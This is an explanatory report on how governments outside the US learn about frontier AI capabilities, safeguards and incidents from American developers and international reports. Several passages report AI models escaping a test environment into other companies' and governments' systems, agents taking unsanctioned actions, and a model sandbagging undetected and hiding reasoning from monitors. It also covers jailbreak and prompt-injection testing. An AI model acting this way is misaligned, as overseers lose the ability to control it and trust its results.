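# How governments outside the United States learn about frontier AI from American developers

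## What do governments need to know about frontier AI, and who holds that knowledge?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose artificial intelligence systems that are among the most capable in existence at a given time. A handful of companies train them. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, Google DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet, and most of their serious competitors are American or Chinese. Their products sell nearly everywhere, so a government that hosts none of these companies still has to decide how to regulate the models, whether its own offices should use them, and how quickly hospitals, banks and power grids must prepare for attacks that the models make easier. To decide, it needs to know what the newest models can do, how they fail, how their developers protect them and what is coming next. Such knowledge is called frontier information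 here, and nearly all of it originates inside the companies.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions, including the European Union, that have to govern models from abroad but can neither license nor tax the companies behind them. France and Canada are the borderline cases, because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train general-purpose models. On outside estimates, however, neither company has used as much as 10²⁶ operations of computing on a single model, the threshold for a frontier model in Californian law.

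### Where the developers and their computers are

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and that all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) come from those two countries. Both figures are based on an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and both need some qualification.

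The claim about models is slightly too strong. The August 2026 edition of *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the think tank CNAS, credits the two countries with "virtually all" of the top-ranked models and cites LMArena, a public leaderboard on which users vote for the chatbot answer they prefer. Such a ranking is evidence of popularity with users, but weaker evidence of the capabilities that worry a security ministry.

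CNAS took the 90% figure from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimated the distribution of GPU clusters, the banks of specialised processors on which companies train and run AI. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of their total performance and China had 15%. The underlying dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's clusters by performance, though Epoch AI thought the overall distribution broadly representative. The institute has since retired the dataset. Its *Geopolitics of AI*, from October 2026, uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The combined share of 82% doesn't show a decline from 90%, because the earlier estimate counts clusters standing at a given date and the newer one counts chips arriving over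 several years. China's share is the least certain number in both estimates, because Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of the country's computing power by the end of 2025.

Who owns the chips affects what governments can find out about frontier AI. Companies held 40% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers in 2019 and 80% in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025. Most frontier developers rent their chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A government may therefore learn very little from a large data centre on its soil. A foreign cloud company can own the chips, and the developer renting them keeps its results private.

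### Five kinds of frontier information

Measured capability means test results, such as whether a model can write working attack code or give real help with dangerous biology. The developer has these results first because it can test a model during training, before anyone else has it. Outsiders can run their own tests after release. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, in eighteen months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt. Such tests don't require the developer's cooperation, but by the time the results are available, attackers can already use the same models.

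The developer is also usually the first to learn of failures and incidents, because it runs the service and keeps the logs. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to try to break into roughly thirty targets, including government bodies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The public learned of the attacks about two months later, when Anthropic published its account in November.

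One exception is that the victim of a break-in may notice it before anyone knows that an AI model was responsible. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment it believed was isolated, had reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* adds that OpenAI's models also got into IT systems of the Australian and Canadian governments. A victim's records can show an intrusion, but the developer's logs are needed to show which model did it and under what instructions. Another exception is that outside testers are the first to learn of failures in their own tests. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems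 or people.

Safeguards are the refusals and filters that keep users from misusing a model, and outsiders can test them directly. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office did so covertly in spring 2026 with four widely used chatbots, and MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that they got past the protections of each in less than twelve hours. The office acknowledged that it had run too few trials to compare the companies. Security mainly means protecting a model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, from theft, and outsiders cannot lawfully test it without the company's consent. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that assessments put both companies at or below the third of five levels on a scale devised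 by the RAND Corporation. Anthropic had conceded in August that its measures would not stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced government hackers. That admission deserves more trust than a reassurance would, because a company has little reason to invent it. Anthropic also said that no leading developer had reached the required level, which is harder to accept on its word alone because the claim concerns its competitors.

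Models in internal use are the hardest for governments to learn about. A developer may use a new model for its own research and coding for weeks or months before release, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the public learned of Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, about two weeks before its announcement because a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft blog post. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators focus too much on the terms of public release and too little on how companies deploy their models. The Hugging Face break-in supports their argument because it resulted from an internal test rather than a product on sale.

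A company is the first to know its own training schedule and release dates, although the US administration has lately shared in some of these decisions. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described officials dictating which firms could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies also have better evidence than ministries about where the whole industry is heading, but they can only forecast it. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. A government could plan around that date but could not check it. Developers also have a commercial interest in what they forecast. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the safety worries are sincere, but that commercial considerations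 matter a great deal to companies facing cheaper rivals.

### Levels of access

How much of this a government can verify depends on the access the developer gives it. The table lists the levels of access, roughly from least to most.

| Access | What a government can learn | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | The developer's own test results, its description of its safeguards, the incidents it chose to disclose | Whether the results hold up, and what the developer left out |
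| Ordinary paid use | How the released product behaves and how easily its refusals give way | What the model could do without its filters; anything unreleased |
| Early access | How a coming model behaves, in time to prepare for it | Full capability, if the filters stay on |
| Safeguards-off access | The most that testers can get the model to do | How the developer guards the model and uses it internally |
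| Internal records and staff | Incident logs, security arrangements, unreleased models, plans | Whatever the developer has not measured or written down |

Access without safeguards matters for measurement because when a public chatbot refuses to write an exploit, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or its safeguards blocked the answer. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), avoided this problem when they compared a Chinese model, Kimi K3, with the leading American ones by running the American models with system-level safeguards switched off. On a 32-step simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about twenty hours, those models reached step 28.5 on average. A tester with an ordinary account could not count on getting that result. But as Woodward and Rogoyski caution, the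 result does not describe the models as customers get them. A government should test with the filters on to learn what a criminal with a subscription can do now, and with them off to learn what a thief could do with stolen weights.

Early access gives governments more time, which is most useful in cyber security, where defenders can use a few weeks' notice to repair their software. It does not necessarily let them examine a model in more depth. Some questions can't be answered by sending prompts to a model, even with few or no filters. For example, whether OpenAI had properly isolated its test environment in July depended on its networks and its staff's decisions. An outsider could find out only from the company's records and by talking to its employees, or from the damage afterwards.

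### The routes

Foreign governments learn about frontier AI by five main routes, which different parties can close. A developer can share information directly through published documents, private briefings or voluntary testing agreements, and can stop when it likes. The US government can pass on what it has learned from American developers. It can also restrict access, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it required a licence before any foreign person could have Anthropic's two most advanced models.

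A legal demand depends less on goodwill, but few governments can make one. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they mapped are in binding law, and that none of the jurisdictions they studied outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. International bodies such as the G7's Hiroshima Process and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are open to many more states, but they mostly pool what companies and member governments volunteer. Chatham House researchers cited by Schwab and colleagues think that serious global coordination will stay blocked as long as private firms hold the data on model capabilities.

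The remaining route is for a government to test models itself. This requires skilled testers and a model to test, which may be a public product, an open-weight model that anyone can download, or a model built at home. CNAS judges that only a handful of countries have the computing power, data, talent and capital to build a competitive frontier model, so nearly every other country has to test models built elsewhere. Several of the states that Schwab and colleagues studied are building the capacity to test models, but almost none of their testing bodies has the power to act on what it finds.

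### Project Glasswing

Most governments had only the lowest level of access to Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the model, which the company believed could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had no plans for a general release. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems, as could more than forty other organisations that Anthropic did not name, according to heise online's *Anthropic*. The company told Platformer that it had briefed senior US officials beforehand, including those at CAISI and the federal cyber security agency. Other governments could read a 244-page model card, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes as the first that Anthropic had published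 for a model it was not selling. Politico asked eight European cyber agencies about their contacts with the company; only Germany's had opened talks, and it had not been able to test the model, The Decoder reports. AISI had direct access, but European governments still did not in mid-May, according to Schaefer's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026). Outsiders could check part of Anthropic's account because it described flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel that the maintainers had already patched. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would later prove it had known the details, and promised to reveal them after a repair. A ministry that wanted to know in April how exposed its own systems were had to rely largely on the company's description. Most governments could first try a model of this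 class on 9 June, when Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with its safeguards on, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

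## How much can a government learn from what developers publish?

Any government can read what a developer publishes on its website, even without an agreement with the company or a law binding the company. The most technical document published there is the system card, in which the developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The system card is the natural starting point for a ministry that has no testers of its own and no contacts at the company.

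### The GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, the day the model was released, states clearly that Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cyber security under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on which safeguards a dangerous capability requires. According to OpenAI, this means that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A national cyber agency can act on that warning, for example by telling hospitals and banks to install security updates faster. But the label doesn't show which systems are most exposed, and the agency may not be able to find out for itself, because only a group of testers would at first have the model for advanced cyber security work, according to *Path to Astra*,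 a notice OpenAI published shortly before the release.

The card also has figures on safeguards, including those against indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect an AI agent that reads it. The share of these attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about 2 in 1,000 now succeed instead of about 38. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, and a model may do better against a familiar attacker than a new one. In one of its jailbreak tests, which try to talk a model out of its refusals, OpenAI allowed for this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. It also worked with an outside firm, Gray Swan, on further prompt injection tests. A government can try similar attacks with a paid account, but its jailbreak results wouldn't match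 OpenAI's, because the company ran those tests without the extra filters that apply to customers.

No outsider can repeat the tests that depend on OpenAI's own records, such as its simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. In that test, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers also have only OpenAI's word that it encrypts saved copies of the model and that its monitoring system alerts staff who can stop a suspicious job.

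OpenAI's admission about its monitors, like Anthropic's about its security, deserves more trust. Astra has more control than its predecessor over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected. Astra was following instructions, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any low score on a dangerous capability, because the score is informative only if the model didn't underperform on purpose.

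The card's section on internal deployment leaves out many details about incidents. OpenAI writes that it imposed strict controls on training and testing after the July break-in at Hugging Face. It writes that it tightened them again when it judged that Astra might reach the Critical level, and paused internal work that didn't comply. The section omits the date employees began using Astra, the number of jobs OpenAI paused and the length of the pause.

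OpenAI has also changed the card since its release, and by 29 September the change log had six entries. OpenAI had corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark after finding a misconfiguration, described more of the limitations of its alignment tests, and removed a chart comparing models on one measure. These corrections are to OpenAI's credit, but a ministry that relies on a card should keep a dated copy.

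### Who decides what goes into a card

Even when outsiders have tested a model, the developer sets the terms on which their findings appear in the card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside testers may publish freely about a released model, but that results from before the release fall under a confidentiality agreement or need its approval. The company and the testers agree on excerpts for the card, but OpenAI has the final say. So although an outside result in a card is useful evidence, the absence of a bad one shows very little.

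OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had run its safety tests on an earlier version of its flagship model and then confirmed the automated results on the final version. In its answer, OpenAI did not mention repeating any manual tests. Both statements date from July 2025, and OpenAI's practice may have changed since.

Definitions can also change from one system card to the next. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover a model that could significantly help people who wanted to build them. It now covers only a model that could stand in for scarce, world-leading experts, so it is harder to reach. In its safety policy, Anthropic called the change a revision, but in the system card it called it a clarification. A ministry that recorded only whether each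 new model had crossed the threshold would have missed the change.

A single system card can also cover products that most readers cannot use. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with two levels of safeguards. Fable is available for general use, with extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cyber security. A government with an ordinary account can therefore check only part of the card.

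### What American state laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of this publication a legal duty. As enacted, its main rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model above the 10²⁶-operation threshold. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including risks from models used only internally. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Companies may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. That gives these documents somewhat more weight than voluntary statements, and governments abroad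 can read them too.

Much of the information a foreign security ministry would most want goes only to US officials. California law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in immediate danger, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law exempts all these reports and summaries from public records requests. The office may pass incident reports to other state bodies and to the federal government, and from 2027 it must produce a yearly summary without company names. The yearly summary is the only part a foreign government can count on seeing, although the EU separately receives confidential Model Reports, which companies send to its AI Office.

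New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 and, after amendments in 2026, largely follows the Californian model. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. The shorter deadline helps officials in New York but does not directly help those in Tokyo or Canberra. California's rules may change too, since OpenAI called for updates to SB 53 in *Pacing our model development* (August 2026).

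### The Hiroshima reporting framework

System cards describe models, but governments can also learn about the companies themselves from a public questionnaire that grew out of the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. The G7 countries began a process on generative AI there, and CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* dates their leaders' agreement on its policy framework to 30 October that year. The framework includes a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with eleven actions that range from identifying risks to public reporting. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to find a way to monitor who follows the code, as the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) recounts. Twenty organisations in ten countries took part in a pilot that summer. The OECD launched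 the finished reporting framework on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, by the count of Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. The sections cover:

1. how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
2. how it manages risks and secures its information
3. what it publishes about its systems
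4. how it governs itself and handles incidents
5. how it marks AI-generated content
6. what safety research it funds
7. how it tries to spread the benefits of AI

No question asks for a model's test scores. The closest one, in the third section, is whether the company publishes evaluation results elsewhere.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of its voluntary reporting framework. It is simpler for small companies and separates companies that build models from those that build applications or merely use them (OECD, 2026). Many open questions have become tick-boxes. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* also contains a new question on whether any national AI safety or security institute takes part in the company's testing. The form requires only a yes or no, so a ministry that reads "yes" would still have to find out which institute took part and what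 it found.

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 25 reports dated 2025 and 35 dated 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* shows that Google was among the first 19 organisations, and Google is probably the American entry that now appears without a name in both years. Amazon reported in 2025 but had not renewed its report. Many of the other organisations are far from the frontier, including a school in South Korea and RATP, the Paris transport operator.

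Meta, xAI and Mistral have never filed a report, although Mistral was among the more than 50 organisations that had pledged by May 2026 to do so. No Chinese developer has filed one either, but they have not necessarily refused. To file, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China meets none of these conditions.

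Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which has filed a Hiroshima report. Some of this overlap is expected, because the index gives credit for transparency. Even so, a government that relied on the Hiroshima framework would know least about some of the companies that outside graders rate lowest.

The OECD's rules require a new report at least every twelve months. At least nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not filed again by the end of November 2026, when all nine reports were more than a year old. OpenAI's two reports have publication dates more than seventeen months apart. The OECD may have caused part of that gap, since it gave 31 of the 35 reports from 2026 the same publication date, 2 October.

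The OECD does not check whether the answers are true before it publishes them. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the secretariat verifies that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but it "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". Organisations attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The only penalty is removal from the OECD's list, which can follow if an organisation gives false information, acts inconsistently with its report or fails to renew. Removal does a company little harm beyond some embarrassment.

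### OpenAI's answers and its system card

OpenAI's first Hiroshima report, *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), describes how the company evaluates risk but refers readers to system cards for outside assessors' findings. Its section on risk evaluation explains that OpenAI sorts models by capability and that a Critical score requires safeguards before development can continue. It says that more than 100 outsiders with backgrounds in 29 countries tested an older model, GPT-4o, and it names the American and British safety institutes and two independent testing groups, METR and Apollo, as assessors. OpenAI answered only "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks.

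A ministry would learn from OpenAI's Hiroshima report how the company organises its testing and whom to ask about it. It would learn from the Astra card, published seventeen months later, that a particular model had reached the Critical level and how often attacks on that model succeeded. OpenAI has since renewed its Hiroshima report, so some of this difference may come from the documents' dates, but most of it probably comes from the questions the Hiroshima report answers, which are about procedures rather than results.

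The same report shows a weakness of self-description. When the OECD asked about secure test environments, OpenAI replied that testing took place in environments that met high security standards, with restricted access, audit logs and monitoring. Fifteen months later, the Hugging Face break-in started from one of the company's test environments. The 2025 answer may have been sincere and accurate at the time, but a government could not have used it to judge whether the isolation would hold. A ticked box for network isolation on the new form would be no better evidence.

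Anthropic put less into its first report, the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), where nearly every answer refers the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub. The Hub contains the material, but Anthropic can edit those pages at any time, so the OECD's copy of the report doesn't preserve what the company claimed in April 2025.

### Studies of the reports

Bogen and her co-authors, most of them from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, made the fullest study of the first round. They read all 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework or worked for developers, deployers and civil society groups. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten combined this with details of particular models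 and one wrote mainly about models, so readers are often comparing different kinds of information. About a third of the reports linked extensively to outside material.

Bogen and colleagues' most important finding for governments is that organisations described testing programmes but rarely gave figures such as error rates, and that most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Companies under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones, because they could point to documents they had already written. These findings are fairly secure because they rest on a reading of every report. The survey is weaker evidence. About half of the respondents knew of the framework without knowing it in detail, but the researchers had deliberately sought out people unfamiliar with it, so the figure can't be used to estimate familiarity across the whole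 field.

The OECD had already analysed 20 of the reports in September 2025 and was more positive. It found that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate risk and that the larger technology companies tended to be further ahead (OECD, 2025). Since the OECD had not verified the reports, it could only establish that large companies describe more advanced practices. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted wide variation in the same material and attributed it partly to the questionnaire's loose structure.

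### What the framework is good for

Supporters can point out that all companies reporting under the framework answer the same questions, and that anyone can read their full answers for free. Reporting takes little work, especially since the revision. The G7 has also gathered 57 countries in support of the process, many of which could never persuade OpenAI to fill in a form of their own. Companies told Bogen and colleagues that writing a report helped them clarify responsibilities and find gaps in their policies, which could make their products safer even if no minister read it.

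The objections are stronger, however, for a government trying to learn about frontier AI. The companies describe themselves, give almost no data on capabilities, and face no real penalty for a vague or outdated answer. The tick-boxes in the second version should make reports easier to compare, but a ticked box contains less information than even a vague paragraph. The framework is more useful for procurement, where an official choosing between suppliers may want to know whether each has a process for handling incidents. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they buy. That would encourage companies to report, but also to make their reports flattering.

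### The delay before publication

A government cannot learn from a system card or a yearly questionnaire about a model whose existence the developer has not disclosed. For OpenAI's Astra, part of the resulting delay can be measured. On 7 August 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach the Critical level, and that it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. The system card came out on 3 September, so OpenAI was working with Astra at least 27 days before other governments could read a full account of its tests. The actual delay must have been longer, because work had begun before the pause, but only OpenAI knows by how much.

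In that case OpenAI at least gave a public warning. The public first learned of Claude Mythos Preview from the accidental leak, about two weeks before the model card of 7 April. Without the leak, a foreign ministry relying on published documents would have had no notice before the card. Under SB 53, a developer's assessment of the risks of such internal use can reach a government office in California before release, but the law gives other countries no right to see the assessment.

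## What does the International AI Safety Report give governments without frontier laboratories?

A government can download every system card but may lack staff who can judge which claims to believe. The International AI Safety Report provides part of that assessment in a free survey of research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it creates and how well anyone can manage them. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), published on 3 February 2026.

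### Who writes it and who may comment

The report dates to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. According to UK AISI, the countries that signed the summit's declaration, including the United States and China, agreed to an international review of the scientific literature on AI risk. The British government then commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist from Montreal, to chair it.

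The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the rules for the first edition. The chair appoints the writers and makes the final decisions on scope and wording. Each participating country nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. Nominees cannot block any text, but they can have unresolved objections printed in a footnote or an appendix.

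Eighteen companies also reviewed the 2026 edition, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the writers used their comments where they saw fit. The eighteen did not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

The rules allow sources without peer review, because the field moves quickly, but the writers must choose high-quality work and acknowledge its limits. Six months after the British government published the rules, Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that an emphasis on peer-reviewed research leaves out the most current information, which companies hold as proprietary. Allowing other sources solves only part of that problem, because the writers can use system cards and company blog posts but not what companies leave unpublished. AISI's confidential test results are presumably excluded too, even though AISI hosts much of the report's secretariat.

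The UK government (2025) said in January 2025 that it would provide the secretariat until participating countries agreed on a long-term international home for it. Nine of the fourteen secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition work at AISI, and the other five work at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec with which Bengio is affiliated. Britain could therefore interrupt this route by withdrawing its staff. It has shown no sign of wanting to, and its AI minister wrote one of the forewords.

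### What changed between the editions

An interim version of the report appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed late that year. The second, which the Australian Department of Industry republished as *Second key update* (2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management.

The clearest change in capability between the two full editions is in the length of programming tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In early 2025, agents could finish some tasks of just under ten minutes about 80% of the time. A year later, they could finish some tasks of about half an hour at the same success rate. At a 50% success rate, the limit rises to about two and a half hours.

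Bengio and colleagues also found that the improvements increasingly came from work done after a model's initial training and from letting the model compute for longer before it answers. Governments can therefore tell less about what a model can do from the size of its training run than they once could.

The International AI Safety Report also found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing before release could miss a dangerous capability. This problem affects all the test results that governments read. OpenAI later admitted that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, which fits the report's warning.

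The 2026 edition also drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI, so a ministry that used the first edition for those subjects will find no update.

### The range for 2030

The International AI Safety Report uses four scenarios for the years to 2030, developed with the OECD. It treats all four as plausible and reports little agreement among experts about which is most likely.

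| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but make errors and need substantial human help |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants that can use a computer and the web, but struggle to learn new skills |
| Progress continues | Complete many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person a month, under broad direction |
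| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own |

This range reflects the uncertainty, but it is too wide to plan a budget around. The figures for computing power also differ widely. In the same chapter, the International AI Safety Report cites forecasts that the computing power behind the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits, and calculates that it would grow roughly 3,000-fold if the recent trend of fivefold growth each year continued. An official who quotes one of these numbers should check whether it estimates what is feasible or extrapolates the recent trend.

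The most usable projection is about the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. That length has doubled roughly every seven months, and if that continued, agents would complete programming tasks of several days by 2030. The International AI Safety Report adds that the test tasks are tidier than real work, which may make progress look faster than it is.

### Two months after publication

The International AI Safety Report used evidence published before December 2025. It concluded that AI was automating more parts of a cyberattack but could not yet carry out a whole one alone. AI systems lost track of what they were doing in long operations and failed to recover from simple errors. They were better at finding software flaws, and in one competition an AI system identified 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted. The report left open whether attackers or defenders would gain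 more.

Nine weeks after the report's publication, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Most governments could not check the company's claims about the model's hacking skills, but joint tests by AISI and CAISI in July make them more plausible, because the leading American models completed most of a long simulated attack. A simulation is easier to attack than a defended network, but the International AI Safety Report had described long sequences of steps as AI's weak point.

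Some of this delay comes from producing the report, since about two months passed between the evidence cut-off and publication. Most of it comes from the yearly cycle. A ministry that consulted the February edition in December 2026 would be reading evidence at least a year old. Interim updates like those of 2025 can shorten the delay, but governments cannot get warnings about a particular model from a yearly survey.

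I don't think this makes the February edition a failure, since it reported that cyber capabilities were still improving and called itself one of several "static snapshots". A government that planned for continued improvement would have been less surprised in April than one that planned only for the capabilities the edition described.

### How much of the evidence comes from companies

The International AI Safety Report puts an asterisk on every reference that a for-profit AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. In the section on cyber attacks, 32 of the 92 works cited (35%) have an asterisk. Many of these come from security firms such as CrowdStrike, and at least 12 come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

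Most of the literature cited is therefore independent of the industry, but the findings depend on companies more than the share of references suggests. In the table of observed cyber threats, 11 of the 14 sources have an asterisk, because the firms that run the models or defend the networks are the ones that see the attacks. The report's example of a largely automated intrusion comes from Anthropic's own account. In the section on biological and chemical weapons, the chart comparing models with human experts draws only on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The one study there that found models helped substantially with harmless tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon comes from an Anthropic system card, while earlier studies had found little or no effect.

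A government that reads the International AI Safety Report to avoid relying on company statements therefore still relies on them for some of the most worrying findings. But it gains a comparison that no single company provides. The International AI Safety Report shows that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards in 2025 under differently worded policies. OpenAI and Anthropic did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that their models had become dangerous enough to require it, while Google DeepMind did so after a model triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk. The report also compares companies' optimistic claims with outside research, such as a study in which experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up when it had slowed them down by 19%.

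The International AI Safety Report can tell governments little about models that companies use only internally. It acknowledges that outsiders know especially little about these systems.

### The American absence

The United States supported the first edition, but Bengio confirmed that it declined to back the 2026 edition. The advisory panel includes nominees from 29 countries, still including China but not the United States.

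The lack of support from Washington probably had little effect on the report's content. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton helped write the report, American developers reviewed the drafts, and the published literature was available anyway. The political loss is greater, because an allied government that wants to discuss model access with American officials can no longer present the findings as common ground. Washington also gave up its chance to comment on the drafts through a nominee, so readers cannot tell which findings it disputes, if any.

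### What governments have done with it

The nominees are supposed to share and promote the findings in their countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel. Some are better placed to do this than others. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, who already works with ministers, while Brazil chose a professor at the University of São Paulo. A seat on the panel also lets countries such as Rwanda and the Philippines read and comment on drafts, which they could hardly expect to do with an OpenAI system card.

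Australia's government has put the new edition on its website. The Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* names the Australian panel member and the local groups that contributed. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword presenting the report as useful for shaping national strategies. The report was timed for the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted.

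In these examples, governments use the International AI Safety Report as briefing material, but no example shows a minister changing a law or a purchase because of it. Such an effect would be hard to trace because the report makes no policy recommendations that a government could cite as its reason.

### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations now has its own scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three years, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the vote was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. China,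 Russia and America's European allies voted in favour.

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. A full report is due in 2027. The United Nations (2026) called the preliminary report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI, although Bengio's team had published its interim version more than two years earlier. The UN's work reaches more governments, however. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), it informed a meeting in Geneva for which the UN brought together all 193 member states.

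The UN panel has a broad mandate covering opportunities as well as risks, and Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report partly to complement it. But Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, as the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) shows. Governments should therefore not count a judgement found in both reports as two fully independent opinions.

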